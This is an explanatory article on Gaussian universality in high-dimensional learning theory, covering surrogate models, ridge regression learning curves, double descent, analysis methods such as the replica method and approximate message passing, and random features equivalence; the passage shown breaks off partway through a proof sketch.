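# Gaussian universality: how far simple Gaussian models predict the behaviour of neural networks

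## What is a Gaussian model of learning, and what does universality claim?

In machine learning theory, the *Gaussian surrogate* of a dataset is an artificial dataset drawn from the Gaussian (normal) distribution with the same mean and covariance. Gaussian universality is the claim that training a learning method on the surrogate gives the same errors as training it on the original data, in the limit where the numbers of samples and dimensions are both large. When this holds for a method, the mean and covariance are the only properties of the data that affect its errors in that limit. Theorists care because they can often calculate these errors exactly for Gaussian data, but rarely for other data.

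The surrogate leaves out much of the structure in the data. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, stored as images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its surrogate matches all 784 means and all 307,720 variances and covariances, yet a sample from it looks like a grey smudge. Universality is the claim that, for certain learning methods, the missing structure does not change the error.

### Inputs, features and errors

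Most of the theory concerns one setting, which Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*, set out in its standard form. There are n training samples. Each pairs an input x, a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses, with a label y, which may be a number or a class. A feature map φ turns the input into p new numbers, the features φ(x). It may leave the input as it is, multiply pixels together in pairs, or pass the input through the hidden layer of a neural network. The predictor is linear in the features. It computes a score

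θ·φ(x) = θ₁φ₁(x) + … + θ_pφ_p(x),

and training chooses the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, θ·φ(xᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

Here ℓ is a loss, such as the squared difference between label and score, and the second term penalises large weights. This procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation*. The training loss is the average of ℓ over the training samples at the chosen weights. The test error is an average over fresh samples, and it may use a different loss. For example, a classifier trained on a smooth loss is usually judged by the fraction of inputs it misclassifies. The *learning curve* plots test error against n.

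Only θ changes during training. If φ is a hidden layer with random, frozen weights, the model is a *random features model*. *Kernel regression* is linear regression on a fixed and possibly infinite set of features, and it also describes very wide networks whose hidden layers barely change during training. When training also changes φ, the network is doing *feature learning*, which the setting above does not describe without further work.

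The covariance matrix Σ records how each pair of features varies together. Its eigenvectors are uncorrelated directions of variation, and each eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. In natural images and sounds, these variances tend to fall off as a power law, with a few directions carrying most of the variation and a long tail carrying the rest. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this pattern among the statistical properties that very different datasets share. The penalty above treats all directions alike, so a Gaussian model with zero mean depends on the inputs only through the eigenvalues and the way the target spreads over the eigenvectors. This simplification makes exact formulas possible.

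Wen and colleagues name two obstacles to analysing the original problem. The weights are defined only implicitly, as the solution of a large optimisation problem, and the features depend on one another in complicated ways. Gaussian replacement removes the second obstacle, because covariances fully describe how Gaussian variables depend on one another. The standard way to handle the first is to take the *proportional limit*, in which n, d and p grow together at fixed ratios. In that limit, the training and test errors typically approach fixed values that don't depend on which random dataset was drawn.

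### The Gaussian models in use

In the simplest model, every input coordinate is an independent standard normal variable, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning that their distribution is the same in every direction. A more general model uses Gaussian inputs with a structured covariance Σ, which researchers can estimate from a real dataset. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) call this the Gaussian covariate model in *Gaussian universality of perceptrons with random labels*.

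In classification, the data have two natural Gaussian surrogates. One is a single Gaussian with the overall mean and covariance of the data. The other is a *Gaussian mixture*, with one Gaussian for each class that matches the mean and covariance of that class. The two differ because a mixture of well-separated Gaussians is not itself Gaussian. Equivalence with the mixture is the weaker claim, because the mixture retains more information about the data. Mai and Liao (2025), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, trace this version to Dandi and colleagues and call it conditional Gaussian equivalence.

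A model also needs labels. In the *teacher-student* setup, a known function, the teacher, produces them, and the learner is the student. A common teacher is y = g(x·ξ), where ξ is a fixed direction that the student is not given. This target is *single-index* because it depends on the input through only one direction; a *multi-index* target depends on a few. Because the teacher is known, theorists can calculate the test error as well as measure it. Other studies assign the labels by coin toss, independently of the inputs. No model can then generalise, so these studies examine how well a model can fit noise.

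Whatever the labels are, the replacement has to account for how they relate to the features. Wen and colleagues match the joint mean and covariance of the features and the underlying signal that determines the label. Matching the features' covariance alone is not enough in general. As Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, two problems with the same feature covariance can have different learning errors if their features and labels relate differently.

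### Ten thousand coins, or one

The central limit theorem is the reason to expect that a Gaussian smudge can stand in for a digit. A toy input shows both the strength and the limits of this reasoning. Let x be d independent fair coin flips, each +1 or −1. The mean is zero and the covariance is the identity matrix, so the surrogate is d independent standard normal variables, even though each coin flip takes only two values and a normal variable can take any real value.

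If every coin has the same weight, 1/√d, the score is (x₁ + … + x_d)/√d, which is nearly Gaussian for large d by the central limit theorem. One measure of how close it gets is the average fourth power of the score, which is 3 for a standard Gaussian and 3 − 2/d for the coins, or 2.9998 with ten thousand coins. A learner that has learned weights like these gets nearly the same distribution of scores from coins as from Gaussian noise.

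If the first coin has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, the score still has mean 0 and variance 1. But it is always either +1 or −1, and its average fourth power is 1 however many coins there are, so adding dimensions does not make the score more Gaussian.

Saeed and Montanari (2022), in *Universality of Empirical Risk Minimization*, built a learning problem in which the best weights are of this lopsided kind. The loss is zero when the score is exactly +1 or −1 and positive otherwise, and the weight vector must have length 1. On coin-flip inputs, the learner reaches zero training loss by using only the first coin. On the Gaussian surrogate, which has the same means and covariances, the training loss stays above a positive constant given enough samples per dimension.

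Weights can also fall between these extremes. With weight a on the first coin and the rest spread evenly, the score is roughly a·x₁ + √(1−a²)·z, where z is a standard Gaussian variable. Its distribution is a blurred version of the coin's two-valued distribution, with two separate peaks once a² exceeds one half. Whether Gaussian models succeed or fail depends largely on where trained weights fall in this range.

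Checking that the weights are spread out is the right test only when the coordinates are independent. Saeed and Montanari define a *domain of Gaussianity*, the set of weight vectors along which the data look Gaussian, and its shape depends on the data. For independent coordinates, it contains the vectors of bounded length whose largest entry shrinks to zero. The test fails in their example of an input with a single non-zero coordinate, at a random position, equal to ±√p. This input also has mean zero and identity covariance, but if all the weights are ±1/√p, as evenly spread as weights can be, the score is always +1 or −1. Its average absolute value is 1, against about 0.80 for the Gaussian surrogate. To cover both cases, Mai and Liao require that the fitted weights not line up with any non-Gaussian variation in the features.

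### The perceptron, where the idea began

Coin-flip inputs are also where the phenomenon first turned up. The perceptron is a classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Its *storage capacity* is the largest number of randomly labelled patterns, per input dimension, that some choice of weights can classify without error. The answer is 2. As *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* recounts, Cover derived it in 1965 by a geometrical argument, and Gardner, partly with Derrida, derived it again in 1988 with the tools of statistical mechanics. For n Gaussian patterns in d dimensions the probability that a solution exists is

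2^(1−n) · Σ C(n−1, i), summed over i from 0 to d−1,

where C denotes the binomial coefficient, and at n = 2d it is exactly one half. Gerace and colleagues point out that the threshold does not depend on the details of the distribution, so long as the data have full rank, and that the early work already noted equal capacities for binary and Gaussian inputs.

The agreement between binary and Gaussian patterns is less certain in other versions of the problem. Krauth and Opper conjectured in 1989 that the two also give equal capacities when the weights themselves may only be +1 or −1. Nadler and Fink, in *Finite size scaling in neural networks*, tried every possible weight setting for Gaussian patterns in up to 30 dimensions and estimated a capacity of 0.796 ± 0.010. The accepted analytical value was 0.833, and earlier simulations with binary patterns had seemed to agree with it. They concluded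 that the conjecture, the analytical value or the interpretation of the older simulations must be wrong. *Storage of correlated patterns in a perceptron* reports that when inputs and outputs are correlated, the capacity is about 1.82 for binary variables and 1.88 for Gaussian ones. This small gap suggests that universality is more likely to hold for purely random labels, which give the learner no reason to prefer one input component over the rest.

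### Three things "universality" can mean

Researchers use "universality" for several claims that do not imply one another. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) separates them as follows.

- **Performance universality**: measures such as prediction risk or classification error are asymptotically the same for the data and for the Gaussian surrogate.
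- **Score universality**: the trained model's score on a fresh input is asymptotically Gaussian.
- **Minimizer universality**: the fitted weight vector is itself asymptotically Gaussian, over random draws of the training set.

The samples must be fresh. Saeed and Montanari stress that scores on the *training* samples generally have a non-Gaussian limit, even when the inputs are exactly Gaussian, because the weights have adapted to those samples.

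Performance universality can hold without score universality, and squared loss is the standard example. Suppose the inputs have zero mean and the labels are θ*·x plus independent noise. The expected squared test error of any weights θ is then the noise variance plus (θ−θ*)ᵀΣ(θ−θ*), which depends on the inputs only through their covariance Σ. Yaakoubi and colleagues tested this case with 50 samples in 30 dimensions, using inputs whose coordinates each had a two-peaked distribution. The surrogate predicted the test error correctly even though the scores were visibly non-Gaussian. The prediction failed when they mixed some absolute-value loss into the squared loss.

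The minimizer can be non-Gaussian even when the score is Gaussian. The Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of each weight, sets many weights exactly to zero, and a variable that equals zero with positive probability is not Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, using a perturbed Lasso and exactly Gaussian data. A fresh Gaussian input still produces a Gaussian score for any fixed weights.

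The opposite combination follows from the formula at the centre of Yaakoubi and colleagues' paper. The score on a fresh input behaves like

x·μ + αz,

where μ is the average fitted weight vector over training sets, α measures how much the fit fluctuates, and z is an independent standard Gaussian variable. This has the same form as the half-and-half coin score. The fluctuations contribute a Gaussian part, while x·μ keeps whatever shape the data have along μ, so the score is Gaussian exactly when x·μ is. Yaakoubi and colleagues derived the formula by assuming minimizer universality and a comparison principle that they left as a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues have since proved a formula of the same form for smooth losses such as the logistic loss, under a condition that limits how widely functions of the data can fluctuate.

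Of the three, performance universality matters most in practice, and "universality" below refers to it unless qualified. It is usually called *Gaussian equivalence* when the surrogate replaces the nonlinear features φ(x) rather than the raw inputs. In both cases the claim concerns the leading behaviour in high dimension, as the definition in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) makes explicit, so small discrepancies at finite size do not refute it.

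### Proved, checked or assumed

Papers that rely on Gaussian models look much alike on the page, but the support for the Gaussian step differs a great deal.

Universality has been proved in some cases. In *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features*, Hu and Lu (2020) proved that a random features model has the same limiting training and test errors as a linear model on Gaussian features with matching covariance. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs, independent Gaussian first-layer weights, a convex loss, a strongly convex penalty and an odd activation function, meaning σ(−t) = −σ(t). Saeed and Montanari later removed the strong convexity assumption. Wen and colleagues list other proved cases, including some linearised two-layer networks, Gaussian mixtures with random labels, and kernel ridge regression on inputs from a sphere.

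Where no theorem applies, the evidence is numerical. Hu and Lu's theorem does not cover the popular ReLU activation, max(t, 0), because it is not odd, but in their simulations with d = 200 and n = 600 the two models' errors were already very close. Gerace and colleagues gave random labels to MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, passed each set through a fixed feature map, and found training losses indistinguishable from the Gaussian prediction. Their theorem covers Gaussian mixtures, not real images, so the result for these images is empirical. The agreement is not always this close. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) tested a formula derived for Gaussian data on four datasets, in order of increasing non-Gaussianity: CIFAR-10, the house numbers of SVHN, MNIST, and a table of mushroom characteristics.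 The fit worsened steadily along that order, though the formula still roughly predicted the trend for the mushroom data.

Often the analysis simply starts with Gaussian data. Simon and colleagues describe a line of work that proves, for Gaussian inputs with single- and multi-index targets, that networks which learn features need fewer samples than kernel methods. These proofs don't replace real data with Gaussian data, so there is no equivalence to prove or check, and they don't show whether the result holds for photographs or text. Wen and colleagues observe that Gaussian equivalence has itself become a common modelling assumption, which some papers adopt only implicitly. Readers then have to work out whether a paper proves the equivalence, checks it or assumes it.

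### Two subjects with similar names

A very wide network with random weights behaves as a *Gaussian process*, meaning that its outputs on any fixed set of inputs are jointly Gaussian over the random draw of the weights. This also follows from the central limit theorem, but the sum is over neurons and the randomness is in the weights, whereas in Gaussian universality the data are random and the weights are trained. The Gaussian-process result holds for any fixed inputs, whether digits or smudges, so it doesn't justify replacing one with the other. Simon and colleagues describe this limit as a solvable reference point for networks whose features do not change during training. A theorist may well use both ideas, taking a kernel from the infinitely wide network and then using a Gaussian model of the data to predict the kernel's learning curve.

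"Universal" has another meaning when applied to representations. Simon and colleagues review evidence that separately trained networks arrive at similar internal representations across random initialisations, architectures and training sets, and even between vision and language models, and that the similarity grows as models get larger and better. They also cite recent work in which the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. Researchers in this area compare networks with one another, and do not claim that the representations are Gaussian or that Gaussian data could replace the networks' training data.

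## How does a Gaussian model turn into a prediction that can be tested?

With Gaussian data, a learner's test error depends on few numbers. Suppose a teacher labels each zero-mean input x according to the signal ξ·x, and a student fits weights θ. On a new input, the student's score θ·x and the teacher's signal are jointly Gaussian, so their two variances and their covariance determine their joint distribution. The test error is therefore a function of those three numbers for any loss, even if θ has a million entries.

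In the proportional limit, where the draw of the training set no longer matters, theorists can write equations for the three numbers in which everything else is given: the covariance eigenvalues, the noise level, the penalty and the number of samples per dimension. Solving these equations for each sample size n gives a learning curve that has no parameters left to adjust and that an experiment can contradict.

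### A curve or a bound

Classical learning theory usually provides a bound instead. Its main tool, *uniform convergence*, guarantees that training and test error are close for every predictor in a class at once, so whichever predictor training selects will do about as well on fresh data as on the training set. Unlike a Gaussian calculation, such a guarantee can hold for any data distribution.

Uniform convergence is general, but it gives only an upper bound on the error, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out. Theorists have also constructed problems, some as simple as linear regression in high dimension, where learning succeeds but uniform convergence fails. A well-known example by Nagarajan and Kolter relies on predictors whose training error is higher than their test error, so a weaker guarantee, which only limits how far test error can exceed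 training error, still holds. In some of the regression examples, even this weaker guarantee fails.

Where bounds do apply, they tend to be loose. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) reports estimated bounds for two modern architectures that were typically about ten times the measured worst-case error. Most were below 100 per cent, which counts as progress in this field. But a bound of 60 per cent is compatible with a measured error of either 5 or 50 per cent, whereas a Gaussian curve that predicts 5 per cent is wrong if the measured error is 50. Simon and colleagues want deep learning theory as a whole to meet the stricter standard, with calculations from first principles that closely predict experiments.

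### The learning curve of ridge regression

The best-known curve of this kind belongs to *ridge regression*, which fits a linear predictor by minimising

Σⱼ (yⱼ − θ·xⱼ)² + δ‖θ‖².

This is empirical risk minimisation with squared loss. The penalty strength δ, called the ridge, equals nλ/2 in the earlier notation, and λᵢ now denotes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Sollich derived the curve in 2001, and others have since derived it in several ways. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) derives it with little more than linear algebra, and the steps below follow that derivation.

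Each input can be described by its coordinates along the covariance eigenvectors, or *modes*. The coordinate along mode i has variance λᵢ, and zᵢ is that coordinate rescaled to have variance 1. The target is Σ vᵢzᵢ, the labels are the target plus noise of variance σ², and the fitted predictor is Σ v̂ᵢzᵢ. The Gaussian model assumes that the zᵢ of the training samples are independent standard normal variables.

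The simplest case has no noise, no ridge, and fewer samples than modes. The fitted coefficients then depend linearly on the true ones, v̂ = Tv, where the matrix T depends on the training inputs but not on the target. Reversing the sign of one Gaussian coordinate leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but flips the sign of every off-diagonal entry in that coordinate's row and column of T, so those entries must average to zero. The average fit to a target along mode i therefore lies only along mode i, scaled by the mean of Tᵢᵢ.

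To find Tᵢᵢ, separate mode i from the rest. A standard identity for matrix inverses gives

Tᵢᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ),

where κᵢ depends on the samples and on the other modes but not on λᵢ. In high dimension κᵢ hardly varies between training sets. Adding or removing a single mode hardly changes it either, so all the modes share nearly the same value, κ. Physicists call this style of reasoning the cavity method.

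A counting rule then fixes κ. Without a ridge, T projects onto the n-dimensional space that the n samples span, so its diagonal entries sum to exactly n. A ridge acts like a tiny equal increase in a very large number of eigenvalues, which together contribute one more term:

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ = n.

The left side decreases as κ grows, so with a positive ridge the equation has exactly one positive solution, which a computer can find almost instantly. The resulting shrinkage factors are Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

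The expected squared error E on a fresh noisy label has three parts. One is the noise, σ². Another is the signal lost to shrinkage, Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ². The remaining part is the variance of the fitted coefficients from one training set to another. Simon, Dickens and colleagues obtain it by differentiating the average of T with respect to the eigenvalues, and for mode i it comes to Lᵢ²E/n. The test error therefore appears on both sides of its own equation,

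E = Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ² + (E/n) Σ Lᵢ²,

and solving for it gives the learning curve:

E = [Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²] / [1 − (1/n) Σ Lᵢ²].

*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives the same curve from random matrix theory and treats κ as a corrected, or renormalised, ridge penalty. Averaged over training sets, the weights fitted to n samples equal the weights that unlimited data would give under a penalty of κ. Limited data therefore acts as an additional penalty, which shrinks as n grows.

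The factor Lᵢ is the *learnability* of mode i, the fraction of the target's coefficient that the fit recovers on average. It is close to 1 when λᵢ is far above κ and close to 0 when λᵢ is far below, so κ acts as a soft threshold that moves down the spectrum as the number of samples grows. Without a ridge, and with at least as many modes as samples, the learnabilities sum to n. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes this sum as a fixed budget of one unit per training example. Raising one eigenvalue makes its mode easier to learn and can only make the others harder. The budget rule holds exactly for kernel regression, with no Gaussian assumption, and it held approximately for trained wide networks in tests on a circle of ten points.

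The denominator measures overfitting. It multiplies the noise by a factor greater than 1, along with any part of the target in modes with learnability near zero, which the learner cannot distinguish from noise. The factor grows without bound as the learnability of n modes approaches 1 and that of the rest approaches 0, because Σ Lᵢ² then approaches n.

Simon, Dickens and colleagues call this derivation for kernels non-rigorous, and they assume that Gaussian variables can replace the kernel's features. But for ordinary linear regression, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues proved formulas of this type in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Their proof includes error bounds at finite size and covers inputs that are linear mixtures of independent coordinates, whether or not those coordinates are Gaussian.

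Several consequences of the Gaussian model are specific enough to test. One is that the training error equals (δ/nκ)² times the test error, whatever the target. Since κ can be estimated from the training inputs alone, a statistician can predict the test error without fresh data. This method, called generalised cross-validation, dates from the late 1970s. A less intuitive consequence is that if a noiseless target lies along a single mode whose eigenvalue is below Σ λⱼ² / [2(Σ λⱼ + δ)], the error should rise from the first sample, because the learner attributes what it sees to modes with larger eigenvalues. Simon, Dickens and colleagues confirmed this in kernel regression. They also found that the predicted curve closely matched the error of networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on several synthetic problems and on small two-class image tasks. These comparisons used squared loss, the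 only loss the formula covers.

### One hundred equal directions

The simplest case has isotropic inputs, so every λᵢ is 1, and no ridge. Suppose d = 100, the total signal Σ vᵢ² is 1, and the noise σ² is 0.25. A predictor that always outputs zero then has an error of 1.25.

With fewer than 100 samples, the equation for κ reads 100/(1 + κ) = n. Hence κ = 100/n − 1, every learnability is n/100, and

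E = [(1 − n/100)² + 0.25] / (1 − n/100).

With n > 100 samples, the learnabilities of the 100 modes cannot add up to n, so κ goes to zero as the ridge does. In that limit every learnability is 1, and E = 0.25/(1 − 100/n).

| Samples n | Learnability | Error from the formula | Exact error at d = 100 | Formula with ridge δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.005 | 0.89 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 0.68 |
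| 110 | 1 | 2.75 | 3.03 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.503 | 0.43 |

The exact values come from a theorem in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019), which gives the expected error for Gaussian inputs at any finite size. The limiting formula is very accurate away from n = d, but about 9 per cent too low at 90 and 110 samples. This gap shrinks as the problem grows. With 900 samples in 1,000 dimensions, the exact error is 2.62 and the formula again predicts 2.60.

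Without a ridge, increasing the data from 50 samples to 90 more than doubles the error, making it larger than the error from always predicting zero. At n = 100 the formula diverges. This happens because some directions vary very little in a finite training sample, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction. Random matrix theory gives a smallest sample variance near (1 − √(d/n))², which is about 0.09 at 200 samples and 0.002 at 110. Least squares divides by these variances, so a little label noise along a direction with little variance produces a very large fitted weight.

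Below 100 samples, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. The vanishing ridge selects the shortest of them, and κ is positive again, which regularises the fit even without an explicit penalty. The ridge in the last column, δ = 25, is the best choice for this problem at every n. With it, the error falls steadily as n grows and is 0.64 at n = 100, where the unpenalised fit diverges.

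Averaging offers another check that variance causes the peak. Atanasov and colleagues show that averaging the weights from B separate training sets leaves κ alone and divides the variance by B. At n = 90, variance accounts for 2.34 of the predicted error of 2.60, so averaging ten fits should bring the error down to about 0.49. (Pooling all 900 samples into a single fit would be better still, at 0.28.)

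The error can peak even without label noise. Atanasov and colleagues also consider noiseless labels and a spectrum with three plateaus, with 10 eigenvalues at 1, 100 at 0.01 and 10,000 at 0.00001. While the learner is fitting one plateau, the part of the target on plateaus it hasn't yet learned acts as noise, so the error can rise and fall more than once as the number of samples grows.

### Double descent and the size of the model

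The same peak appears when n stays fixed and the model grows. Test error often falls, rises to a peak at the size that just allows a perfect fit to the training data, and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this *double descent* in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Textbooks had long drawn test error against model size as a U, because a small model misses real structure and a large one fits noise. This implied that a model with enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly should predict badly. Physicists had already studied the peak in linear models and neural networks around 1990, and in 2019 several groups, including Hastie and colleagues, worked out the whole curve for linear regression.

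In a Gaussian example from Belkin, Hsu and Xu, the label depends on 100 independent variables with total signal 1 and noise variance 0.04, and the learner fits 40 samples using a random subset of the variables. The expected error is 1.72 with 20 variables, 25.7 with 38, 1.57 with 60, and 0.67 with all 100. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.04. The largest model has the lowest error of these, with 2.5 times as many parameters as samples.

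Past the peak, a larger model can use variables that the smaller models left out and that had been acting as noise. The variance also falls. Hastie and colleagues explain that with more columns, the shortest weight vector that fits the data can be spread across more weights, so its length tends to shrink. Growing the model therefore has an effect much like strengthening the penalty.

This calculation shows, without using a neural network, that larger models need not overfit, but it does not show that they always generalise better. Hastie and colleagues find that in isotropic problems where the model already contains every relevant variable, error is lowest when there are fewer parameters than samples. Belkin, Hsu and Xu find the same when the learner adds variables in order of importance rather than at random. Hastie and colleagues also study a model in which a few hidden factors drive the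 target and each new feature is another noisy measurement of those factors. In that model, error keeps falling as the number of features grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, also warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always generalise better.

The peak matters less in practice than its fame suggests. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, observe that it is generally absent from scaling studies of language models and vision transformers. They suggest this is because of regularisation, including the implicit kind from stopping training early. The ridge column above shows that a well-chosen penalty can remove the peak. They credit the phenomenon mainly with making researchers reconsider memorisation and the meaning of model complexity. In the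 Gaussian model, the number of parameters is a poor guide to overfitting unless one also knows the spectrum, the target and which of the many perfect fits the training procedure selects.

### Tools for other losses

Ridge regression is unusually easy to analyse because its weights have an explicit formula. There is no such formula for the logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines or the absolute-value loss, but Wen and colleagues list several techniques that still work when the features are Gaussian. Each technique reduces a problem with thousands of unknowns to a few scalar equations, which serve the same purpose as the equation for κ above.

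The **convex Gaussian min-max theorem** replaces a random matrix by two random vectors. One first rewrites the fitting problem as a minimisation over the weights θ and a maximisation over an auxiliary vector w, with one entry per sample, so that the data matrix X appears only in the product wᵀXθ. For isotropic Gaussian data the theorem then permits the exchange of this product for

‖w‖ g·θ + ‖θ‖ h·w,

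where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors. With 200 samples in 100 dimensions, 300 random numbers take the place of 20,000. The new problem depends on the weights mainly through their length and a few inner products, so it collapses to an optimisation over a few scalars. Gordon proved in 1988 that the original optimum is unlikely to lie below the simplified one. When the problem is convex in θ and concave in w, the reverse also holds, and *The Gaussian min-max theorem in the Presence of Convexity* (2014) puts the two together: the chance that the original optimum strays from a given value by more than some margin is at most twice the chance for the simplified problem. The method is fully rigorous, but it needs Gaussian data and convexity. *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ₁-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020) uses it for boosting, a procedure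 that builds one strong classifier out of many weak ones.

Theorists use an algorithm called **approximate message passing** to predict a trained model's error. Each round multiplies the current estimate by the data matrix and its transpose, applies a simple function to every coordinate, and subtracts a correction term. Reusing the same data in every round would normally create complicated dependence between the estimate and the matrix. The correction cancels the leading part of this dependence, so in high dimension each round's input looks like a scaled copy of the true weights plus fresh Gaussian noise. A recursion for a few numbers, called state evolution, tracks the noise level. If the algorithm's fixed point is also the minimiser of the training loss, the recursion's limit gives the minimiser's error. Bayati and Montanari proved state evolution for Gaussian matrices in 2011, and the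 full argument is rigorous for convex problems such as the Lasso.

The **replica method** comes from the physics of disordered magnets, and Gardner used it for the capacity of the perceptron. It assigns each weight vector a probability that falls exponentially with its training loss. The logarithm of the normalising constant Z, averaged over training sets, then contains the errors of interest. Averaging a logarithm is hard, so physicists use the identity

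log Z = lim (Zᵐ − 1)/m as m → 0.

For a whole number m, Zᵐ describes m copies of the learner that share one training set, and its average is manageable for Gaussian data. The calculation then extends the result to m = 0, usually by assuming that all copies are interchangeable. Neither the extension nor the assumption has a general justification, so a replica result is a conjecture until someone proves it by other means. However, the replica method has a good record, and it handles non-convex problems that the min-max theorem cannot. For the ridge curve, for example, it gives the same formula as random matrix theory.

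**Dynamical mean-field theory** follows the course of training, whereas the other three methods mostly describe where it ends. Under gradient descent, every weight influences every other through the data. In high dimension, the combined influence on any one weight amounts to a random Gaussian force plus a memory of that weight's own past. The theory therefore tracks one representative weight and requires the statistics of the force to match those of the motion it produces. This gives closed equations for the training and test error at every step, even when the loss is not convex and training stops early. Physicists first derived the equations heuristically, and since 2021 mathematicians have proved them for broad families of gradient methods on Gaussian data, over any fixed number of steps. The unknowns are functions of two training times, so the equations are harder to solve than the one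 for κ, and theorists usually have to solve them numerically.

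## Why can nonlinear features or non-Gaussian data be replaced by Gaussian ones?

The learning curves above assume Gaussian features, but neural networks do not produce them. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on half of all Gaussian inputs. Yet the Gaussian formulas give the right errors for a layer of such neurons, provided that its weights are random and stay fixed during training. Part of the explanation is a short calculation with covariances. The rest requires a much longer proof about how training can affect the output weights.

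### A ReLU layer as a noisy linear layer

Feed an input x with d independent standard normal coordinates into a layer of p neurons. Neuron i has a random weight vector wᵢ of length close to 1, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix W. With an activation function σ, the layer outputs σ(Wx). The *random features equivalence* is

σ(Wx) ≈ μ₀ + μ₁Wx + μ*z,

where z consists of p independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for every input and independent of it. If t is a standard normal variable, the coefficients are

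μ₀ = E[σ(t)], μ₁ = E[tσ(t)], μ*² = E[σ(t)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The equivalence means that output weights trained on either side reach nearly the same training and test errors, but the two sides need not be close for any particular x.

For ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and μ₁ = 0.5. The average of σ(t)² is also 0.5, so μ*² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091 and μ* ≈ 0.301. A straight line therefore accounts for 73 per cent of the variance of a neuron's output, and the noise term replaces the other 27 per cent.

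That noise term looks wrong at first, because the gap between a ReLU and a straight line is a fixed function of the input, with nothing random about it. Its justification is that the gaps of different neurons are almost uncorrelated. If two neurons have overlap ρ = wᵢ·wⱼ, the covariance of their outputs is

μ₁²ρ + c₂²ρ² + c₃²ρ³ + …,

where the coefficients c₂², c₃² and so on come from the curvature of σ and add up to μ*². Random directions in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, with overlaps of about 1/√d. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the linear term gives 0.0250 for ReLU, and the exact covariance is 0.0258. For d = 10,000 and ρ = 0.01, the linear term is only 0.3 per cent too low. But a neuron's overlap with itself is 1, so the whole of μ*² enters its variance. The covariance matrix of the layer is therefore close to μ₁²WWᵀ + μ*²I, which is exactly the covariance of the noisy linear layer.

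### What such a model can learn

In the surrogate, the input enters only through Wx, so the score is a linear function of x plus a constant and noise. Because the original random features model is equivalent to the surrogate in the proportional limit, it also learns at most the linear part of its target, and the rest of the target acts as label noise.

The curvature of the neurons is of so little use because there are far fewer neurons than quadratic functions of the input. With d = 1,000, there are about 500,000 independent quadratic functions. A layer of 2,000 neurons provides only 2,000 random combinations of them, so on average it can capture at most about 0.4 per cent of the variance of a target such as x₁x₂, however many samples it trains on.

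The limitation matters less for some targets than for others. If the label is the sign of ξ·x, a linear score can explain at most 2/π, or 64 per cent, of its variance, so the squared error stays above 0.36. A classifier based on that score can still be accurate, because the boundary between the classes is linear.

With more data and more neurons, the restriction no longer holds. Misiakiewicz (2022) shows this for kernel ridge regression on inputs from a sphere. When the number of samples n is of order d^ℓ, where d is the input dimension and ℓ is a whole number, the kernel fully learns the part of the target with degree below ℓ, partially learns the degree-ℓ part, and learns nothing of higher degree. The proportional limit is the case ℓ = 1. In 1,000 dimensions, learning quadratic structure takes hundreds of thousands of samples, and at that scale the noisy linear surrogate predicts the wrong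 errors.

The nonlinear part of the features cannot help with prediction in the proportional limit, but it helps the model memorise. The features Wx alone span at most d dimensions, so no output weights could fit arbitrary labels on more than d samples. Adding μ*z makes such a fit possible once p is at least n. In a very wide layer, the noise vectors of different samples are nearly perpendicular, and they affect the fit like an additional ridge penalty. Misiakiewicz calls the corresponding effect in kernels self-induced regularisation.

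### Swapping the samples one at a time

Matching covariances are not enough to prove the equivalence, because the output weights depend on the training features, and training could produce weights that depend on the features' non-Gaussian structure. Hu and Lu ruled this out for random features using Lindeberg's strategy for proving the central limit theorem. They start with the nonlinear features, replace one training sample's features with their Gaussian counterparts, refit the model, and repeat until every sample's features are Gaussian, keeping the labels fixed throughout.

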